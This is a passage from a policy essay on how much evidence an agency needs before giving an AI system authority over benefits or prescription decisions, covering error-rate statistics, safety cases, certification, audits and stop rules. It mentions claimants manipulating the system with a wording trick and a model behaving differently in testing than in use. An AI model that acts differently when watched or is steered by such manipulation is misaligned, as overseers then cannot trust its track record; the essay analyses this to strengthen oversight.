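| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But an agency that gave the system full authority after 1,250 clean cases could not rule out 240 severe errors a year. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean cases. An official would have to read every one, which would cost $900,000 at the $30 a claim assumed earlier.

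Utah's phases are much better for detecting an unsafe system than for showing that a system is safe. If 1% of renewals were dangerous, the 250 cases in phase 1 would have a 92% chance of including at least one, and a physician could stop it. If 0.1% were dangerous, that chance would fall to 22%. The 1,000 cases in phase 2 would then have a 63% chance of including one, but the patient might already have taken the drug before a physician reviewed the case.

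An agency might respond by requiring a record with no severe errors, but this has the same drawback as a fixed ceiling on them. In the earlier example, the officials make 100 severe errors a year, a rate of 0.1%, and the AI system would make 70. If the agency required 3,000 cases without a severe error, enough to show that the system is no worse than the officials, the system would have only a 12% chance of passing. The agency could allow some errors and check more cases, since one error in about 4,700 cases gives the same upper limit on the error rate as none in 3,000. But it would have to check roughly 80,000 cases to have a 90% chance of recognising that the system is better than the officials.

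### Failures too rare to count

Researchers on self-driving cars met the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars.

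Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so by the first calculation, 3.9 million miles, or about two months of driving, is enough for injuries. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reported that its taxis had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. That distance was ample for injuries but only about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock required for deaths.

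The benefits agency could likewise track a milder and more common harm, such as rent arrears after a wrongful refusal, as an early sign of evictions. This works only if the same faults in the system cause both. A system might handle ordinary claims very well and still fail people in refuges because they have no fixed address.

Aviation needs failure rates too low to measure in any practical amount of testing time. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If software may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, the average time between failures is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for one failure would be about 114 years.

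Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to track how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, and extrapolate. But this relies on a statistical model that nobody can check at very low failure rates. The second is to have several teams write the software separately, so that the other versions can outvote one version's mistake. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together only once in a million cases. But separate teams' programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program a million times, and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

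An agency might try the second shortcut, for example by requiring two AI models to agree before it refuses a claim. This could well prevent some errors. But the agency can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both models will be wrong, because they may have learned from much the same text and will both read the same file, even if it is misleading. It would have to measure how often they fail together, which brings back the original problem of counting rare events.

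Legal decisions rarely require aviation's standard, and 30,000 cases are within reach of a large agency. But the argument applies to any harm so grave that even a few instances a year would be unacceptable. An agency can make such harm less likely by limiting what the system can do, without having to estimate a tiny error rate. Utah's ban on controlled substances works this way, because a fixed list can block a drug regardless of the chatbot's output. The benefits agency could use ordinary software to send every claim that mentions an eviction notice to an official. It would have to test this rule, but that is much easier than proving that a language model never makes a certain mistake.

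### What spoils a track record

When authority moves in stages, it isn't safe to assume that future cases will resemble those already checked, or that someone would have noticed an error. The rule of three depends on both assumptions.

A cautious institution starts with its easiest cases. Utah left out injectable drugs and drugs that need routine lab monitoring, which protects patients but makes the results look better than they would across all renewals. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add more medications, including some injectables, once the system has proved safe. Good results with cholesterol tablets would be weak evidence that it can renew injectables safely. Patients also choose whether to use the chatbot, and the office admits it doesn't know how those who use it differ from those who don't.

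Suppose the benefits agency's system is wrong on 2% of simple claims and 20% of complicated ones, and complicated claims make up a tenth of the total. A first stage limited to simple claims would have an error rate of 2%, but the rate across all claims would be 3.8%, and more than half of the errors would affect people with complicated claims. The agency should move each type of claim to the next stage based on that type's own results, as Utah now does with groups of medications.

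Unreported errors are harder to correct for. After about three months, Utah's office said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a patient whose stomach bleeds may blame the illness rather than the renewal, and some harms take longer than three months to appear. The doctor who first prescribed the drug might make the connection, but the system doesn't alert that doctor to the renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic's terms of service also stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". That clause could have discouraged injured patients from coming forward, and the state proposed removing it.

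If reviewers notice only half of the severe errors, the rule of three becomes 6/n, so after 250 cases in which they find no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%. Sampling weakens the check further. Suppose a system in Utah's phase 3 issues 10,000 renewals in a month and five are dangerous. Physicians who read a random 5% would miss all five 77% of the time, and those who read 10% would miss them all 59% of the time. An agency that relies on samples should therefore also look for harm in other ways, such as telephoning a random selection of people whom the system refused or comparing its decisions with later evictions and hospital admissions.

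People also learn which answers get approved. A patient whose renewal stalled after they mentioned dizziness may leave it out next time, and Pavelle says many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Colombia's government once allocated social benefits using a poverty score based on a household survey. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that after local officials learned the formula, suspiciously many families scored just below the eligibility cut-off. Early applicants haven't yet worked out the rules, so early results may understate later errors. An agency should compare results from recent months with those from the first months instead of pooling them, which could hide a rise in errors.

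Finally, the system changes. Doctronic plans to update it regularly and feed clinical results back into its training. When reviewers found some of its referrals too cautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients, but the adjusted system would renew prescriptions that the old one had sent to a physician, and the old results are least informative about those cases.

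The count of clean cases therefore restarts after any substantial change. The benefits agency would need almost four months to decide 30,000 claims. If its supplier replaced the model every three months, no version would be in use long enough to decide that many.

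## Weighing evidence that points different ways

An agency may find that its evidence conflicts. Suppose the benefits agency's trial confirms the error rates assumed earlier: 5 wrongful denials and 9 wrongful grants per 100 claims for the AI system, against 8 and 6 for officials. With each wrongful denial counted as three wrongful grants, the system looks better. Adversarial testers then discover a way of writing claims that would raise the system's wrongful grants to 20 per 100 claims if every claimant used it.

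Averaging the two results would be meaningless because the trial measured how the system handles claims as people write them today, while the testers measured what could happen once people learn the trick.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

| Evidence | Failures it reveals best | How the developer could shape it | How well it carries over to new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Common mistakes on familiar kinds of claim | Easily, by training on similar cases or publishing only the best scores | Poorly if real files are messier or the rules have changed |
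| Adversarial test | Weaknesses that someone could exploit | By limiting the testers' time and access | A weakness usually lasts until someone fixes it, but finding none proves little |
| Trial | Ordinary errors, compared with those of officials | With difficulty, if outsiders lock the system and score the results | Well to similar claims, until claimants change their behaviour |
| Track record | Rare errors, slow harms and changes over time | By starting with easy cases or defining incidents narrowly | Well for the same version and type of claim |

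Developers have good reasons to inflate a score and few to invent a weakness. The agency should therefore be slower to dismiss an unfavourable result than a favourable one, unless a rival company paid for the test.

### Rating certainty, as medicine does

Medical panels often have to reconcile large trials, small trials and patient records. Many use a system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. As Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a panel rates its certainty about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. It can lower a rating for five reasons, which apply easily to the benefits agency:

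- **Risk of bias.** The experts who scored the claims could see which decisions came from the AI system.
- **Inconsistency.** Two trials gave very different error rates, and nobody knows why.
- **Indirectness.** The trial covered different claimants, or measured something other than what matters.
- **Imprecision.** There were too few cases.
- **Publication bias.** The supplier may have kept unfavourable studies to itself.

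*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts randomised trials at a high rating and observational studies at a low one. A study with no comparison group almost always drops to very low. Utah's five-month results would therefore give very low certainty that AI renewals are better than ordinary ones.

Harms that only the treatment can cause are an exception. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found serious bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000. It needed no control group because such bleeding is so rare in other people. Adversarial findings can be equally convincing without a comparison if the attack works only on software, as with text that officials can't see. A persuasive style of writing might fool officials too, so the agency should also test officials on the testers' claims.

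Indirectness matters most for the agency's conflicting evidence. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the virus changed, laboratory tests showed the antibodies had become much less effective against it. A guideline panel then recommended strongly against using them, without waiting for new trials. The old trials were still accurate, but they had tested the antibodies against a form of the virus that had largely disappeared. If the trick became public, the agency's trial would be in much the same position.

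The agency might therefore have high certainty about wrongful denials and very low certainty about future wrongful grants. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and otherwise make conditional ones. A conditional recommendation here could be a limited transfer of authority.

GRADE makes a panel's judgments visible, but other people might judge differently. Studies of one leading tool for assessing bias have found that reviewers often disagree when they use it.

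### Arguing from evidence to a claim

Several highly rated findings may still not add up to a good argument for transferring authority. Engineers set out the whole argument in a safety case. They start with a claim that a system is safe for a particular use, divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and notes its later use for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

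The benefits agency's main claim might be that the AI system does less weighted harm than officials when it decides claims under a fixed income limit. At least three things must then be true:

1. The system makes fewer weighted errors on claims as people write them now.
2. Claimants can't manipulate it enough to reverse that result.
3. The agency would notice a serious new fault and stop it quickly.

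The trial supports the first claim, but the testers' discovery undermines the second, so a larger trial would not repair the argument, no matter how good its results were.

Engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters for an AI safety case and marks which remain open. One of the open ones is that the case doesn't derive its target of 1 in 10,000. An open defeater shows where the argument needs work, but it doesn't mean the case will fail. The agency could answer the testers' defeater by fixing the system and testing it again, or by narrowing the main claim to decisions where the trick would do little damage.

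People who write safety cases usually want approval, which can bias their work. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The agency should pay someone independent to look for defeaters, meaning reasons the safety case might be wrong, and publish its answers to any that are found.

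### How far a clean record should change our minds

Evidence also arrives at different times. The agency has test results before its AI system decides any real claims, and later it has a track record too. Bayesian inference combines them by starting with a probability, called a prior, based on the test results and updating it as the track record grows. But a manager who wants the system approved could choose a prior that is too favorable.

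Conservative Bayesian inference makes this harder. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor to state only what the earlier evidence can support, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target". Many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least confidence.

Suppose officials make severe errors in 0.1% of claims, and the agency wants to be 95% sure that the system's rate is no higher. After its tests, it is 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.01%. The most cautious prior gives a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is just above 0.1%. After n claims without a severe error, the odds that the system is good enough are

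odds = θ / (1 − θ) × [(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]<sup>n</sup>

where θ is the starting confidence (0.9), ε is the target (0.0001) and p is the highest acceptable rate (0.001). The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each clean claim multiplies them by about 1.0009, so the agency needs about 830. If it were only 50% sure at the start, it would need about 3,300, and at 10% about 5,700. The rule of three, which ignores earlier evidence, gives 3,000.

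Zhao and colleagues' results for self-driving cars follow the same pattern. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile. An assessor who was 10% sure would need 476 million. The rule of three gives 275 million.

A single severe error can undo the advantage of a favourable start. A very good system would hardly ever make one, so the cautious assessor treats the error as strong evidence that the system isn't very good. If the agency assumes that no system could have a severe-error rate below 0.001%, it would need about 5,400 claims in total after the error, with no second severe error. Without a lower limit of this kind, no number of claims free of severe errors would restore the agency's confidence.

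The agency also needs to know which kind of error occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even this cautious method can be too optimistic if the assessor knows only the total number of failures. In one example, the system needed about a thousand times as many further correct decisions after a failure when false alarms and missed dangers were counted separately.

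A clean record does not justify unlimited use either. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how much further trouble-free operation such a record supports. If the agency was 92% sure beforehand that its system had no fault that could cause a severe error, 3,000 claims without such an error would make it 95% sure of handling another 15,000 without one, or nearly two months' work. If it was only 50% sure beforehand, the same record would give it that confidence for another 600 claims, or about two days' work. The second case is more realistic for a language model.

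These calculations treat each claim as an independent test, but a long run without errors may only reflect a period of easy claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if earlier evidence is weak and results may be related, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as the error-free run gets longer.

A new version of the system, or a new type of claim, raises a similar difficulty. In Zhao and colleagues' example, one version of a car has completed the 69 million miles. An assessor who is certain the next version is at least as safe needs no more driving. One who is 99% sure needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80% sure needs another 170 million, more than the first version needed.

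The starting confidence is the weakest part of the method, because nobody knows what share of legal AI systems with good test results go on to meet such a target. The agency should therefore publish its answer for several starting values, and lower all of those values when testers find a serious weakness.

### The evidence ladder

Bouzoukas (2025), in *The Evidence Ladder*, proposes a simpler scheme for AI that judges people. It has five levels:

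1. The creators' own tests, and anecdotes.
2. Simulations and tests on past cases.
3. An independent audit.
4. A monitored field trial that the institution can reverse.
5. Certification with continuing review.

The level required rises with the stakes. Product recommendations need only Level 1 or 2, while deciding who is eligible for welfare needs a Level 4 pilot followed by Level 5. Bouzoukas also puts the burden of proof on suppliers.

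Under the ladder, institutions must also check which people the evidence comes from. During the pandemic, a British algorithm adjusted teachers' predicted grades using each school's past results and cut the grades of many pupils at less advantaged schools. A benefits pilot limited to online applicants could similarly miss the people who struggle most with the process.

The ladder's simplicity would help a legislator who wants to know what a supplier has done. But it ranks kinds of evidence, not results, and Bouzoukas leaves the choice of measures to each field. Two systems could both complete a field trial and have very different error rates. The ladder also has no rule for weighing conflicting evidence. The benefits agency's trial belongs near Level 4 and the testers' discovery at Level 3, but the trial's higher level is no reason to disregard the discovery.

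### Working through the conflict

The agency can calculate how common the trick would have to be before the AI system did more harm than officials. Let w be how many times as bad a wrongful denial is as a wrongful grant, and s the share of claimants who use the trick. For every 100 claims, the weighted totals are:

- Officials: 8w + 6
- AI system: 5w + 9 + 11s

The system is better as long as s is below 3(w − 1) / 11, where 11 is the rise in wrongful grants, from 9 to 20, if everyone uses the trick.

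| Weight on a wrongful denial | Officials | AI system, nobody uses the trick | AI system, everyone uses it | Share at which the system loses its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 35 | About 55% |
| 2 | 22 | 19 | 30 | About 27% |
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 25 | Any use makes it worse |

This assumes that the trick doesn't fool officials or help eligible people whom the system would have refused. If it does either, more claimants could use it before the system lost its lead. The calculation also assumes that the same people apply, and being wrong about that could be much more serious. At three to one, the system's lead equals 6,000 wrongful grants a year. If the trick attracted 6,000 extra ineligible applicants and they all succeeded, the lead would disappear even if no existing claimant used it.

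It is harder to estimate what share of claimants will use the trick. While only the testers know it, the share may be close to zero. Once the trick is public, the share will depend on how easy it is to use, how likely the agency is to notice and what happens to people it catches. A form of words is easy to copy. An advice website could put it in a template letter, and honest claimants might use it without knowing it was a trick.

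Many people don't cheat even when they could, so 100% is probably too high a forecast. It is still the right figure for planning a full transfer, because the agency has no data to support a lower one. At 100%, the system is better only if a wrongful denial is at least 4.7 times as bad as a wrongful grant. An agency that wants to assume a lower figure should show that it could detect the wording and return the work to officials before use reached 55%.

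### What the agency could still hand over

The trick affects grants, the decisions the agency would otherwise have transferred to the system first. Larger wrongful grants do more damage, so the agency could let the system grant small claims and only recommend decisions on larger ones.

Suppose the limit is $200, and each person can receive one automatic grant a year. If everyone used the trick, the system would wrongly grant 14 more claims in every 100 than officials do, at a cost of at most $2,800. Having officials read those 100 claims would cost $3,000, at the $30 each assumed earlier. In the worst case, the agency would roughly break even, before counting the cost of running the system. With a limit of $2,000, it could lose up to $28,000 on every 100 claims.

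A limit on each payment doesn't control the number of applicants, so the agency should also cap the total the system can pay out each month and send claims to officials once payments reach the cap. Ordinary software could compare the stated income with tax records before any payment, which might stop the trick from working.

### Matching evidence to authority

The table lists the proposed minimum evidence for each degree of authority. It applies only to decisions that an institution may legally transfer and that don't need to stay with people for other reasons. Each row adds to the requirements above it. The table uses GRADE's certainty ratings to rate the evidence that the arrangement is at least as good as the comparator.

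| Degree of authority | Certainty | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI drafts | Low | A benchmark on the institution's own files that counts omissions and invented facts |
| 2. The AI recommends and an official decides | Moderate | Both error rates on those files, adversarial tests, and a trial showing that officials do no worse with the advice than without it |
| 3. The AI decides unless an official intervenes | Moderate | Shadow testing on live cases with both error rates inside their margins, and a measured share of errors that officials stop in time |
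| 4. The AI decides subject to appeal | High | A supervised track record and a separate test on high-stakes cases, neither suggesting more severe errors than officials make; no known weakness that would reverse the result if everyone used it; evidence that people who are wrongly refused manage to appeal |
| 5. The AI decides finally | High, including for severe errors | Several years of results at degree 4 on the same type of case, checked by outsiders |

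If officials catch few of the system's errors, degrees 2 and 3 should need the same evidence as degree 4, because the system is in effect deciding. But the evidence normally required for degree 3 would be enough to let the system make small capped grants alone, since the cap limits the harm from the trick and nobody needs to appeal against receiving money.

A stricter version would require two independent trials and let any unfixed weakness block a binding decision, however small the payment. Its supporters could point out that suppliers influence much of the evidence, that a model may behave differently in a test than in use, and that a bad system such as Robodebt can run for years. These are good reasons for more caution before a system stops someone's existing income, but weaker reasons to forbid it from awarding a $200 grant.

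A looser version would let the system decide subject to appeal after shadow testing alone, and treat the first year of binding decisions as the remaining evidence. In its favor, officials have never had to pass tests like these, and delay harms claimants if the system is better. But an agency with 100,000 claims a year receives 3,000 in 11 days, so it could collect a supervised record first with little delay. A tribunal with 500 cases a year would need six years to collect as many, and its supplier would have replaced the model long before then. Such a tribunal has a better argument for the looser version, though it could first try pooling its results with other tribunals that use the same system for the same kind of case.

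## Certifying the system, monitoring it and withdrawing authority

An agency that considers its evidence good enough still has to define exactly what it is approving, decide who will be responsible for it and plan how the approval could end. Aviation and medical regulators do this through certification. A certifying body attests that a defined system meets set requirements for a stated use. It names someone responsible for keeping the system within those requirements, and it can suspend the approval if that person doesn't do so.

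A trial only measures how a system performed on certain cases, and the result remains true of those cases even if the system later gets worse. In the case of IDx-DR, the FDA then used the trial results to permit the use of a specific product for specific patients, with the manufacturer accountable for it.

### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators start by asking what would happen if a piece of software failed. DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, has five levels, and the software's level depends on the answer.

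| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to fly | 69 | 18 |
| C | A much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a change of route | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

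The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts this standard as one way to comply with American rules, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). None of the standard's objectives requires measuring a failure rate, because Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test software for long enough to measure failure rates as low as aviation needs. Developers instead have to show that they worked carefully, for instance by tracing every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test of that code.

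The benefits agency could borrow both ideas. It could require more independent checks for decisions that might leave someone homeless, even if such cases are rare. It could also trace each of the AI system's written instructions to a section of the statute and to a set of test claims. This would reveal any legal rule the instructions had missed, such as the protection for jobseekers that Australian agencies failed to build into their software.

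But the agency couldn't trace anything inside a language model, which has no line of code for the income limit. The model may not follow an instruction even if it is correct. Evidence of careful work can therefore supplement measured error rates, but can't replace them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been adapting certification to machine learning. In a 2024 concept paper, it divided AI systems into three levels by their authority. At Level 1, the system assists and a person decides. At Level 2, the system may decide and act, but a person oversees everything and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved.

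The 2024 paper gave guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, and it initially ruled out machine learning in software at the two highest levels of criticality. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed new version that explores Level 3. Aviation regulators have spent years on systems that people supervise before trying to write guidance for systems that act alone. This is a good argument against starting a transfer of legal authority with the gravest decisions.

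In a conference paper, EASA (2026) explained that a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such verification, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. An official who signs a recommendation without reading it would not have verified it.

### Self-driving vehicles

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a certification scheme closer to what an AI legal decision-maker would need. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally". Each authorisation specifies the places and circumstances it covers, because a car that is safe on a motorway may not be safe in a village. A company or person must have general responsibility for the vehicle at all times. That company or person must be competent, reputable and financially sound, and is listed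 on a public register.

This part of the Act was not yet in force in June 2026. The secretary can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles, and a consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

The principles must aim for the Act's standard of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), 56% of respondents to an earlier consultation supported this standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

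The department decided against a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Few self-driving vehicles will be on British roads at first, so the data would be too sparse to show whether they had met the target. Collision records also vary in quality between police forces, and they are available only after the vehicle is on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as predicting hazards and adapting to the weather. Government examiners have already adapted their framework for human driving tests to assess self-driving vehicles.

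The department assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will also be as safe as them, and yearly reports on the vehicles' performance are meant to check this. The benefits agency has much less reason to rely on behaviour, because it decides 100,000 claims a year and a panel can establish within weeks whether the decisions in a sample were right. The agency should therefore set numerical limits as well.

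The Act's standard would also help a legal institution whose officials are overworked. A "careful and competent" official has read the whole file and knows the current rules. If an agency's officials are too busy to do either, their average error rate is a low standard, and the agency could instead compare the system with a group of officials given enough time to decide a sample of claims. The British safety charity RoSPA warned in its response to the government that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. The draft principles would accordingly forbid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, and a benefits agency could adopt the same rule for groups of claimants.

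### Why passing an exam isn't enough

Professional licensing seems the most natural model for an AI system that does a professional's work. A future lawyer studies law, passes an exam and, in many countries, practises under supervision before working alone. The exam covers a tiny part of what a lawyer does, but it is informative because examiners can assume that a person who passes has other, more basic abilities. Someone who can analyse a difficult contract question can almost certainly read a scanned letter, notice that two documents contradict each other and understand that it is wrong to invent a court case.

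An AI system may have some of these abilities without the others. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam, while language models of the same generation were inventing court cases. Newer models are much more reliable, but an exam score still shows only how a system does on exam questions, so the agency has to test every other ability it would take for granted in a person.

Licensing also continues after the exam. A lawyer who neglects clients can lose their income and reputation, but that threat doesn't work on software. Supervised practice suits software much better, and the staged transfer in Utah is a version of it. Professional bodies can also limit a licence to one field, just as the agency could approve a system only for income checks.

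### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and helping judges or arbitrators research facts and law and apply the law to a case. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system into use. The provider must also manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

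For systems used in benefits and justice, the provider does its own assessment, so a benefits agency that built its own system would also certify it. The provider signs a declaration that the system conforms and registers it in an EU database. No outside body has to check the assessment first, although national authorities can investigate later and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system.

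The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate either. The provider must state how accurate the system is, which would give claimants and courts a figure to challenge. Public bodies that use such systems must also assess the effects on people's rights beforehand. These duties would improve the agency's documentation, but a declaration of conformity would not show that the system is better than officials. It also wouldn't permit replacing a judge, because the Act's preamble says that final decision-making in court "must remain a human-driven activity".

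The duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay was meant to allow time for the necessary standards and support measures. Until December 2027, the Act doesn't require a conformity assessment that a European agency could use as evidence, so the agency should set its own conditions.

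### Approving changes in advance

A certificate covers a defined AI system, but suppliers often change their systems. Requiring a new approval for every change might keep the agency using a system with known faults, but if no change needed approval, the agency could end up using a system that nobody had approved.

The FDA deals with this through predetermined change control plans. In the plan, the manufacturer of a medical device describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations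 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

The benefits agency could write a similar plan. Suppose the income limit rises every April. The plan might let staff update the limit in the system if the system then decides 500 test claims close to the new limit without an error. It might also let staff send a larger number of doubtful claims to officials, since this reduces the system's authority. It should not let them extend the system to disability claims, a new use that would need its own approval.

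Such plans work for changes that people can describe in advance. Nobody can say how a supplier's next language model will differ from the current one. The plan can specify tests the new model must pass, but a model that passed them would still be a different system.

### A dossier and a trigger

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes rules for unplanned changes. An American agency that relies on an AI system would keep a "Model and System Dossier" as part of the record that courts review. Much of the dossier would overlap with the file described earlier for court challenges, but it would also include the sources of the training data, a monitoring plan, a log of every change and the supplier's limits on outside inspection.

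A "material" change to the model would require the agency to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. Caputo would judge whether a change is material by four kinds of effect:

- It changes outcomes, for example the share of disability claims the system approves.
- It changes which factors drive the decisions, even if the totals stay the same.
- It affects some groups of people differently from others.
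- It replaces the basic design of the model instead of adjusting it.

The agency would fix thresholds for outcomes in advance, but the overall approval rate is a poor measure to base them on. Suppose the agency runs the old and new versions on the same 3,000 claims. Each refuses 1,200, but they disagree on 90 claims, half of them newly refused and half newly granted. The approval rate is unchanged, yet at the agency's yearly volume about 3,000 people would get a different answer, and 1,500 of them would lose a payment they would have received under the old version. The agency should therefore count changed decisions, and run the old version twice as a control.

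A legal objection to the proposal is that the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that courts may not impose more procedure on agencies than the Administrative Procedure Act requires. Caputo replies that a model change that alters the standard being applied amends the agency's rule in practice, so the Act's existing procedure for amendments should apply. That is persuasive if the new version in effect starts treating gifts from relatives as income, but much less so if it applies the same rule with a few more mistakes. Claimants might care just as much about those mistakes, though. Legislation would be a safer basis for the proposal than waiting for courts to adopt it.

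Caputo would reward agencies that keep their dossiers, test and monitor their systems, and have an independent auditor confirm this. Courts would presume that the technical side of these agencies' decisions was reasonable, though claimants could still win by proving a specific flaw. The auditors would include units inside the agency, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central reviewer for the systems with the greatest impact.

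The presumption gives agencies a good reason to test, but it also gives them a reason to run a token audit. The Board of Veterans' Appeals ran a quality review for nearly 15 years that had no appreciable effect on its errors. A court should therefore ask what faults the audit has found, not only whether it took place. Caputo also accepts that the proposal will have failed if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the models, because the dossier would then only add paperwork.

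### Monitoring the benefits agency's system

Suppose the agency has let its AI system decide claims under a fixed income limit. Each year, experts re-decide a random 5,000 of the 100,000 claims without seeing the system's answers, and they find no severe errors. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. That would be about 60 severe errors a year, or 120 if the experts overlook half of those they see.

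The audit is also slow to reveal a new severe fault. If a fault starts to cause 100 severe errors a year, about eight people will suffer one in the first month, and the audit has a 65% chance of including none of them. After six months, the chance that it has included nobody affected is still 8%.

Auditing some deliberately chosen claims would help. In the earlier example, 200 claims a year come from people who would lose their homes if refused. A random 5% audit would include about ten of them, and reading the other 190 at $30 each would cost only $5,700. The agency won't be able to identify every such claim, so it still needs the random audit.

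The random audit detects ordinary mistakes much faster. It covers about 417 decisions a month. If the system wrongly denies 5 claims in 100, as in its trial, the experts should find about 21 wrongful denials a month. The agency could set an alarm to go off when they find 31. If the error rate stayed at 5 in 100, chance would set off the alarm in about one month in 50. If the rate rose to 8 in 100, the same as for officials, the alarm would go off in about 70% of months. At 12 in 100, it would almost certainly go off in any given month.

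A month's audit would include only about 21 people from a group that makes up 5% of claimants. For groups this small, the agency should pool several months of results or audit more of their claims.

Appeals offer an earlier but less reliable warning. A rise in successful appeals may mean that the system has got worse, or only that a charity has started helping people to appeal. A fall may mean that claimants have stopped understanding the letters. The agency should track how many people appeal after a refusal and how many of them win, for each group and language, and use the audit to find out why either figure has changed. Where officials still review the system's outputs, Caputo suggests also recording how often each official rejects one, because an official who never does may not be reading them.

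Finally, the agency should run a fixed, secret set of old claims through the system every month. If the system's answers change by more than chance, someone has altered it. The supplier may have done so without notice. If the answers stay the same but the audit finds more mistakes, new claims probably differ from the old ones. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which might do badly on claims about long covid. The agency should also repeat its adversarial tests, because new ways of manipulating language models will appear after the first tests.

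### Who can stop the system

Managers who have staked their reputations on an AI system can nearly always find a reason to wait for more data. Before the system starts work, the agency should therefore decide what would make it stop using the system. All the figures in this table are assumptions.

| What happens | What the agency does | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| A month's audit finds 31 or more wrongful denials | Officials decide all refusals | Head of audit |
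| A year's audits find eight severe errors, or two with the same cause | Officials take over the types of claim affected | Head of audit |
| Someone uses a known trick on real claims | Officials decide any grants it could affect | Head of audit or head of security |
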